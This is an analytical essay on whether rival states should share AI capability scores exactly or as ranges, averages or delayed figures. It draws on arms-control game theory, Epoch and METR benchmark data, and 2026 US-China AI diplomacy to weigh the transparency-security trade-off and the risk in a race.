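# Reporting AI capability scores between rival states as ranges, averages or delayed results

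## What are AI capability declarations, and why make them less exact?

An AI capability declaration is an official statement by one state to another about how capable its AI systems are. A state whose best model scores 163 on an index of AI capability could report that exact score immediately, a range ("160 to 170"), an average ("our five best models average 158"), or the exact score a year after measuring it. All four statements are true, but they differ in how much the rival learns and how soon. The last three are worth considering because an exact, current figure may help the rival as well as reassure it. Arms control scholars call this problem the transparency-security trade-off.

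A capability score is a number for how well an AI system performs on a defined set of tests. A band, such as the "160 to 170", is a range that contains the score without giving its exact value. Aggregation means reporting one figure for several models together, such as the average over five models. A lag, such as the year's wait, is the time between measuring a score and releasing it.

A declaration of this kind would be a confidence-building measure, an often voluntary step that states take to reduce uncertainty about each other without limiting what they may build. The idea goes back to the Cold War. Governments set up direct lines for nuclear crises, reported arms transfers to one another, and invited foreign observers to exercises that might have looked like preparations for an attack. They also exchanged data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. Shoker,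 Reddie and colleagues (2023) collect these cases in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* and explain the appeal of such measures, which involve fewer parties than a treaty, are easier to negotiate, and can start small. Governments can also change or drop them more easily, which is a weakness as well as an advantage for declarations, because a state that dislikes what its figures reveal can stop reporting them.

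The larger aim is arms-race stability, meaning that neither side sees a reason to build up faster in response to the other. It is harder to say whether better information always serves that aim.

### Two ways of measuring capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. A score of 163 means little without other models' scores to compare it with. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch gives these scores for the best model at the time: 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The state in the example, at 163, would have been about three months behind the frontier in September 2026.

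That conversion from points to months uses Epoch's growth rate. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year before that. A later Epoch data insight, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At either rate, a ten-point band covers eight or nine months of progress at the frontier. Epoch also revises its tables, so o1 scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A state that declared an ECI score would therefore have to name the edition, or a revision could look like a change in its models.

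The other measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives about four months.

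If a state keeps pace with the frontier, a year-old declaration would understate its ECI score by a fixed amount, 14 or 15 points, and its time horizon by a factor of eight. Over that year, an ECI score of 163 would rise to about 178, while a time horizon of four hours would double three times, to 32 hours.

The time horizon is also hard to measure precisely for the most capable models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could estimate only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". A state with a model that capable could declare only a minimum on this measure, even if it wanted to be fully open.

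Epoch and METR publish figures that a rival can look up, so a declaration would add most when they have nothing to publish, because a company has not yet released a model it has trained or a military keeps one to itself. For a released model, a government would mostly confirm what outsiders can already test.

### What a declaration is for

The most obvious use is to correct a rival that thinks too highly of you. Suppose the state at 163 has a rival whose intelligence service puts it at 175. Those 12 extra points amount to about ten months of progress at the frontier, a lead that exists only in the rival's estimate. The rival may still pour money into closing it. Shoker and colleagues give misperception a prominent part in the bloodiest wars of the twentieth century, both world wars among them, and it is the main reason they offer for wanting confidence-building measures in AI at all. A declaration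 of 163 would shrink the imagined lead, if the rival believed it. (The same declaration would correct an underestimate just as well, which the declaring state may be less keen to do.)

A state might also want to show restraint. Suppose it has announced a slower pace of development and its latest declared score is 163. On the recent trend, its score would rise to about 170 in six months. If it declares 163 again instead, that supports its claim of restraint but doesn't prove it, because the state may have run into technical trouble or kept its best model out of the test.

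Declarations can also warn a rival of a jump, which is a rise in capability well above the recent trend, such as 15 points in three months where the trend would give four. A rival that discovers a jump through espionage, or by encountering the new system in use, has to guess what happened and what will come next. Advance notice from the declaring state leaves less to guess. It also tells the rival that it has fallen behind. Of the three uses, warning is probably the one where the declaring state has the most to lose by being exact and prompt.

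All three uses are inferences from what confidence-building measures have done in other fields. No government has publicly tried any of them with AI scores.

### Where diplomacy stands

The proposal closest to a declaration is in a three-year-old paper by Shoker and colleagues, which came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Its list of possible measures includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation of models, watermarks for AI-made content, joint exercises, and "dataset and evaluation sharing". An evaluation is a test, so the last item means sharing ways to test a model, but not necessarily the results for one's own model.

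The paper also gives a reason to expect that governments will share the tests more readily than the results. It separates research on performance, which makes models more capable, from research on safety, which keeps them from doing harm. Companies often publish safety evaluations while guarding their methods for improving performance, and the paper suggests that states could cooperate on safety in the same way. But it adds that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about national capabilities. Capability scores, like methods for improving performance, are information that states would guard.

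During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the American lead was of the utmost importance, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

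In September, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for AI-related incidents. Both points appear in the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and in the White House account in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the talks must not drift towards global governance, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

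An incident alert resembles a capability declaration, since a report that an AI agent broke into a foreign network also reveals what the agent can do. The practical obstacles would be similar too. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Companies build most of the leading models, so a government that wanted to declare a score would presumably also have to get it from them first.

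Bessent came closest to discussing measurement in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said that the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, which is the purpose of a confidence-building measure.

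Two governments can exchange testing practices, and even agree on how to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, without disclosing how their own models performed. This could still help them declare scores later. Declarations would need common testing practices, because a score of "163" is informative only to a rival that knows the test behind it and trusts the way the state ran it. Nothing Bessent said on 10 November implies that the governments intend to declare scores.

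Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout contains nothing about tests or scores. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

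The most specific result came afterwards from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, VOA reported the following week. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A capability declaration would require more from both sides, because it needs a named test, a date and a figure that somebody vouches for.

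Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, VOA reported. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He did think dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. No rival states are publicly known to have agreed to exchange AI capability scores, whether exact or inexact. The evidence on ranges, averages and delays therefore has to come from formal models of arms races, rivals' declarations about other weapons, and calculations.

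## What can a rival do with an exact score?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model of the transparency-security trade-off and tested it on three arms races. They ask why states mostly refuse arms control when it could save both sides a great deal of money, and when a state could dispel the fear of secret cheating by letting the other side look.

### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

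In the model, state B could build new weapons in secret, and state A wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. If B stays closed, A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. B can also open up by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or voluntarily reporting information. A capability declaration would be a form of voluntary reporting.

B will keep a deal if cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, and ignoring the discount on future gains, the condition is:

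[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed so far. S is what the two sides together gain from having a deal, G is what B gains from new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented numbers λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 50, the condition holds if τ is at least one third. If the weapons are more decisive, with G = 80, τ must be at least two thirds. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

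The more B opens up, the more likely A is to detect cheating, but A may also learn things from inspectors and reports that would help it in a war or an arms race. Past some point, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The security requirement is that B's openness stays below that point. Suppose B is safe only up to a detection chance of one half. A deal can then cover weapons that need a detection chance of one third, but not those that need two thirds.

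If openness didn't make B less secure, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapons. B could open up until A was practically certain to catch it cheating. In this model, fear of cheating blocks agreements only because the openness needed to detect cheating also puts B at risk.

The model leaves out information that would help the state revealing it, because that state would publish it anyway. By the same reasoning, an exchange of AI scores would mostly add figures that at least one government would rather keep secret. The model doesn't fit this case perfectly, since a declaration sets no limit that a state could break. The rival wants to rule out a hidden lead or a jump, and applying the two requirements to that is an inference.

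### Three arms races

After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office was responsible for concealing the programmes. But the office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. For Coe and Vaynman, the case shows that a severe trade-off between transparency and security can prevent a deal even when there are no weapons left to find. It also suggests that a state's refusal to declare a score isn't proof of a secret lead. Iraq was an extreme case, though, because inspections there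 could have helped the United States organise a coup, which an AI score wouldn't do.

In the second case, the great powers agreed between the world wars to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspection, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. AI models are probably more like the aircraft factories than the battleships. A government whose models are worse than its allies assume would have the same reason as Britain to keep its score secret.

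The Cold War comes closest to a before-and-after test of whether rivals agree more readily when verification reveals less. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of missiles and bombers, which would have needed inspections that neither really wanted. They reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers from space. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, and it became possible once negotiators found a form of inspection that revealed less.

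Other factors complicate these comparisons. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix. They also cite Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who later wrote that his side had opposed inspections mainly to hide its "weaknesses and inadequacies". Some of this secrecy protected generals' reputations more than it protected the country. The three races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off matters a great deal if Coe and Vaynman have explained them correctly. But we can't infer from that figure how often the trade-off blocks agreements in general, and none of these weapons was software.

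### When better monitoring is better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks how new technology changes the trade-off. She argues that small satellites make agreements more likely because they watch from outside and need nobody's permission. A drone that flies over a base by agreement is more of a problem because it can change course and collect more than the agreement allows. Its owner can't easily prove that it didn't, so the drone lacks what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control".

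She concludes that AI makes agreements less likely. She is writing about AI as a tool for analysing intelligence, but one of her reasons also matters for declarations. A state used to have a fair idea of which details it needed to hide. If a rival can use AI to combine fragments from many sources, a detail that looks harmless may help it work out what the state wanted to hide.

A declared score does well on demonstrable control, because the declaring state chooses one figure and hands over nothing else. But the state can't control what the rival already knows. If the rival has satellite pictures of the state's data centres and records of its chip purchases, an exact score might let it estimate how much capability the state gets from its computing power, and so how good its methods are. Neither the score nor the rival's existing information would show that alone.

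### What the number is good for

No rival has yet had an official AI score to use, so the uses described here are inferences. The most obvious is measuring the gap. A rival whose best model scores 155 learns from a declared 163 that it is eight points behind, or six to seven months at the recent rate of progress. It can then spend more, cut its safety testing short, or relax. A single overall score is enough for this if it is recent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk among companies. If one company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. Knowing the gap could also calm a rival that had feared a larger one.

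A rival can also learn from a score that a result is achievable. With the best public model at 167, a declared score of 180 would show that another ten or eleven months' worth of progress was already possible, while a declared 169 would be unsurprising. The rival could learn this from the overall score alone, but would need scores by field to learn what the progress consisted of.

The Soviet atomic bomb programme is a documented case of such news spurring a rival. The German invasion of June 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research. Soviet intelligence then obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atom bomb was feasible. According to a New York Review of Books article on the historian David Holloway's work, the report and intelligence about a German project made Stalin think seriously about resuming the research, even as German armies advanced into his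 country. It resumed in 1943 on a laboratory scale. The Maud Report presumably gave reasons as well as a conclusion, so Stalin learned more from it than he would have from a score.

The better-known disclosures of August 1945 are a weaker example. By then, the Soviets seem to have been convinced for some time that atomic weapons were possible, as *Time* reported. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) recounts how the United States released an official history of its bomb project and the basic science behind it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet Union quickly published a careful translation, which even included a sentence the Americans had cut from their second edition, about a problem that had nearly stopped their reactors. But the official history, known as the Smyth Report, outlined methods, which a score does not.

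Espionage gave the Soviets far more than the Maud Report's conclusion. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, detailed design information helped them build an exact copy of the American bomb, which they tested in 1949. A score could have the same effect on a rival as the report's conclusion, but it could never replace a design. Even that effect would probably be smaller in AI, because both sides already expect scores to keep rising and would learn something new only from a jump.

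A rival needs scores by field to find out where the other side is strong or weak. Two models can both score 163 overall even if one is much better at breaking into computer networks and the other at biology. Separate scores would help a rival decide which of its defences to strengthen first, and might show it where the other state is unprepared. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose such details about the models they use internally, including any leap in a field such as cyber-offence, so that outsiders can spot dangers early. A hostile government could also use these details to plan.

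A less obvious use of an exact score is to check one's own intelligence. Suppose a rival's analysts have two estimates of the score of a state's best model, 164 from an informant and 171 from a study of its data centres. If the state declares 163, that suggests the informant is well placed and the other method needs work. The analysts can apply that lesson to undeclared systems. An overall score is enough for this, but a detailed profile would let them check their sources field by field. All of this assumes that they believe the declaration. If they don't, they will use their sources to check it instead.

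The two sides may not benefit equally from exact scores. In 1951, the CIA studied what each superpower would learn from inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote its finding that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was limited. The CIA expected the United States to gain more on general conditions, such as the state of the economy or the quality of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. With AI scores too, the side with poorer intelligence would presumably learn more from an exact figure.

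### Don't companies publish scores already?

Rivals already know how capable released models are, but they know less about what companies have built and not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a theoretical paper from 2026, includes this gap in its model of AI competition by assuming that others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, once the firm deploys them.

The gap isn't always there, as Anthropic's Mythos model shows. Anthropic used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing the model, the company published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a large leap in its cyber capabilities. A foreign government could read them, but only because Anthropic chose to publish. A declaration would add the most information when a company or military hasn't published its results, but that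 is also when it would give the most away to rivals.

Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks are manageable for companies, because the public can get summaries while auditors and regulators see the sensitive details in confidence. Rival states, however, have no common regulator. Coe and Vaynman consider a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep what it learned secret. A state could also infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

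### A score is not a model

Even an exact score is among the less damaging things a state could disclose, because a rival can't run a model from its score. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how disclosing weights, training data or model designs has come to count as a security vulnerability. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or secret methods was one of the most common events, and the victims often found out too late. The games show what the players thought worth stealing, though they don't prove what governments would do.

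The tests behind a score are more sensitive than the score itself. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance AI capabilities in general.
- It may help the rival more than oneself.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor.

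They think it is harder for rivals to cooperate on evaluations than on verification methods or shared safety protocols. One reason is that a good test often includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival can use to improve its own models. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as such a technique, and some developers now build it into their systems. A test for a dangerous capability also lets anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress. And a rival that has the test questions can train its models on them to inflate its scores.

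A score alone carries little of this risk, but the rival also needs to know the test. The two governments could use public benchmarks, which would reveal nothing new. But the questions may already be in models' training data, and Charnock and colleagues warn that two benchmarks they recommend may be getting too easy for the best models. A secret test avoids the training data problem, but the rival then has to trust the result. Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. If these work between governments, a rival might be able to confirm a score without seeing the questions.

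## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race safer or more dangerous?

The case for telling a rival the truth draws on a long-standing explanation of war. Two states that knew each other's strength could foresee roughly how a war would end and agree to a similar outcome without fighting. They often fail because each has to guess the other's strength and has a reason to bluff about its own. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, report that formal work on conflict treats this combination of uncertainty and incentive to bluff as a central cause of war. They caution that researchers usually don't know whether a result from one model would hold in a differently built one.

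In Debs and Monteiro's model (*Known Unknowns*, 2013), peace prevails when a rival can see a state investing in weapons, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapons before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) analyzes two states that start with no secrets from each other, build up their forces, and then bargain in a crisis. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The same incentive would presumably make states reluctant to exchange exact AI scores.

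Baliga and Sjöström (2008) argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that secrecy can leave both sides better off. In their model, a big power has to decide whether to attack a small power that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons. Some big powers would attack anyway, some never would, and opportunists would attack only if they thought the small power was unarmed. The small power has a strong reason to arm if inspections always reveal the truth, but it may not arm if nobody can be sure, because the doubt protects it. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and give the example of Saddam Hussein, who refused to remove all doubt about weapons he no longer had because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

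Rivals stay unsure whether a silent state is armed only if armed states stay silent too. If every armed state revealed its weapons, rivals would know that the silent ones were unarmed. In the model, an armed state may keep quiet because it fears looking like the kind of state that would pass weapons to terrorists. Ambiguity also has a drawback, since an opportunist sometimes attacks a state that turns out to be armed.

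By analogy, a state with weak AI models might feel less need to catch up while its rivals are unsure how weak those models are. This is an inference, and the effect would matter most if a low score invited pressure or attack.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Competitors racing for a new technology can also hurry into an accident that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger for AI. Several teams compete, each can gain ground by taking fewer precautions, and the team with the highest capability after subtracting its precautions always wins. In the model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on how much they mind losing to each other.

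Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the idea to two states and add luck, so that the state in front can still lose. Their model has these parts:

- **Capability (x)** is a state's research strength, a random draw between 0 and μ with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (s)** is the state's choice between 0, no precautions, and 1, full precautions. If the winner chose 0.7, its technology works with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.
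- **Performance (k)** is x − s. Dropping all precautions gains a state one unit, so a large μ means that research strength matters more than corner-cutting.
- **Enmity (η)** is how much a state minds losing, from just above 0 up to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − η.
- **Decisiveness (m)** is how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

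The chance that state i beats state j is:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain. Each state chooses its safety to maximise:

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

The first part is the value of winning without a disaster, and the second is what remains if the rival does so.

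Emery-Xu and colleagues model the race in three cases. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level. With private information, each state knows only its own capability. Strong states then take more precautions, because they can expect to win anyway, and weak states take fewer. With public information, each state knows both capabilities and chooses its safety level based on the gap between them.

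Public knowledge has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart cut fewer corners, because the one behind would gain little by it and the leader has no need to. Rivals who learn that they are close cut far more corners, because a small gain in performance may decide the race. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6 and riskier beyond that. Having no information is never riskier than private information, but that case has little practical use here, since a state must measure a score before declaring it.

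Suppose two equally strong states know they are equal. If decisiveness, m, is very high, either can win by giving up a little safety, so each keeps cutting safety further to get ahead of the other. If m is low, giving up the same amount barely improves a state's chance of winning, so both restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability react much less to a change in m.

### The risk when the smallest lead wins

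The effect is easiest to calculate when m is extremely high. The safety levels below come from Emery-Xu and colleagues' strategies, which match those of Armstrong and colleagues in this limit. The examples and percentages are calculated from those strategies, with μ = 2 and η = 0.9.

With public scores, the leader wins, and its safety is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With private scores, the stronger state also wins, but its safety is its own capability divided by 1 + η, again up to 1. Three pairs of states show the difference:

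| Capabilities of the two states | Disaster risk, public scores | Disaster risk, private scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 and 1.7 (both strong, close) | 89% | 5% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 (far apart) | 0% | 37% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 (both weak, close) | 89% | 84% |

Publishing capability scores does the most harm when two rivals are both strong and closely matched. If the scores stay private, each rival assumes it is probably ahead and takes care. When the states are far apart, publishing removes the risk, because the leader no longer has to worry about a rival just behind it.

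The overall risk is an average over all possible pairs of capabilities. With public scores, it is the leader's missing safety (1 − gap/0.9) multiplied by the probability density of the gap (1 − gap/2), added up over gaps from 0 to 0.9. This gives about 38%. Gaps above 0.9 add no risk because the leader is then fully safe. With private scores, it is the winner's missing safety (1 − x/1.9) multiplied by the probability density of the winner's capability x (x/2), added up over x from 0 to 1.9. This gives about 30%. If neither state knew even its own capability, both would choose full safety and the risk would be zero.

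A gap of eight percentage points is modest and depends on μ. With μ = 1.44, the value in the published example, the same calculation gives about 49.5% for both cases. So public scores may be barely worse than private ones, even in the most decisive race. Nobody has measured μ or m for AI.

### Could a less exact report keep only the calming effect?

Knowing about a large gap calms a race and knowing about a small one makes it more dangerous, so a report that revealed only large gaps might seem ideal. A state far behind would learn that cutting corners is pointless, and two close rivals would not learn how close they were. This is an inference about declarations, which Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model. In their model, states know a rival's capability exactly or not at all. Armstrong and colleagues mention "uncertain and fuzzy" information about capability in a footnote, as a possible refinement.

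Hiding a small gap may still reveal that it is small. If both states know that the report would show any large gap, and it shows no gap, they can conclude that they are close.

This problem arises whenever two rivals declare the same band. Each then knows its own score, but only that the other's lies in the same range. This is equivalent to the private case, with the width of the band in place of μ. With η still at 0.9 and m still extremely high, a shared band 0.5 wide gives a disaster risk of 82%, compared with an average of 81% if the same two states published exact scores. With a band 1 wide, half the full range when μ is 2, the risk is 65% with the band and 63% with exact scores. The band is safer only if it is wider than about 1.44.

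These figures are again a calculation from the published strategies. They suggest that a narrow band gives close rivals almost no protection in a very decisive race, because it still tells them that they are close. A band wide enough to leave real doubt would protect them, but it would also hide many of the large gaps that calm rivals down. (Two close states on either side of a band's edge are a separate problem, because they may think they are further apart than they are.)

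Vague declarations are less necessary in a less decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that exact public knowledge is safer than secrecy in such a race, so a government would have to justify a vague declaration on other grounds, such as keeping useful information from its rival.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races, including the missile race that began in October 1957. That month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and built up quickly. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40.

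Emery-Xu and colleagues see this "missile gap" as an example of the danger of private information. The United States believed it was behind and took risks to catch up. The researchers suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly disclosing its capabilities.

An honest Soviet figure would have corrected the American estimate, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the build-up. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, most of them added after it knew it was ahead by ten to one. According to the model, knowing the gap was that large should have calmed the United States, so other motives must have kept the programme going. Missiles are also an awkward test of a model about being first to a new technology, because states could keep adding to their stocks.

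Khrushchev's example is also relevant to the case for declarations. He made a false public statement about Soviet capability, which fed the fear that a true one might have reduced. Whether a rival would believe an honest figure after a false one is a separate question.

The other case is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched that same October. Each side knew the other had a satellite programme, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he pushed forward the delayed Vanguard project. An American attempt failed in December, and the first success came in January 1958, four months after Sputnik. The rivals were close and the news was public, the combination Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to be dangerous.

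The sudden American hurry fits the model well. It is weaker evidence of a disaster risk, since Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves think the space race was probably less risky overall than other technology races. Sputnik also demonstrated a working technology and publicly humiliated a rival, and a confidential score would do neither. The American responses to the missile boast and the satellite are also hard to separate, because both came from the same state in the same month.

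The other two cases are South Africa's hidden nuclear programme, which did not set off a race, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind don't try to catch up. Together, the four cases cover each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. They show how the mechanism could work, but four chosen examples can't establish how often it does.

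A recent experiment casts more direct doubt on the calming effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised that player's risk of a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

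Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less. The leaders' behaviour fits the model, but the players who were behind didn't give up. The strongest predictor of a player's unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by their opponent in the previous round. The researchers had not planned this analysis of 338 participants in advance, and the results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment also had no condition in which players couldn't see how the race was going, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. It does suggest that a score revealing a moderate gap could lead the state that is behind to take more risks.

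### One prize, fixed capability and two players

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that only two states compete, that their capabilities stay fixed during the race, and that only one wins. An AI race may differ on each point.

Small leads are dangerous because there is only one prize. If second place were almost as good as first, two close rivals would have less reason to cut corners. War-gaming gives mixed evidence on whether there would be a single winner. In the 43 games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which is evidence against a single winner. But races also often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Those players evidently thought losing mattered a great deal.

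The basic model by Emery-Xu and colleagues assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. They also consider a version in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. This raises the risk, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. That version seems closer to AI, where a company in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

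The AI race may become more or less decisive over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues see such a change in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is most useful early in a race and most dangerous near its end.

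They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure and suggest using confidence in rapid progress as a rough sign of how decisive states think a race is. In 2023 they dismissed talk of imminent human-level AI as media hype. The best scores have risen steadily since then, so by their measure governments probably think the race is more decisive now. That would weaken the case for exact declarations, though steady progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that a small lead is decisive.

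Some later models keep this basic structure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for the chance of winning, but replaces decisiveness with technological uncertainty. Two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and the model takes the size of the front-runner's lead as given. It is therefore useful for studying the choice to pause, but not for comparing secrecy with disclosure.

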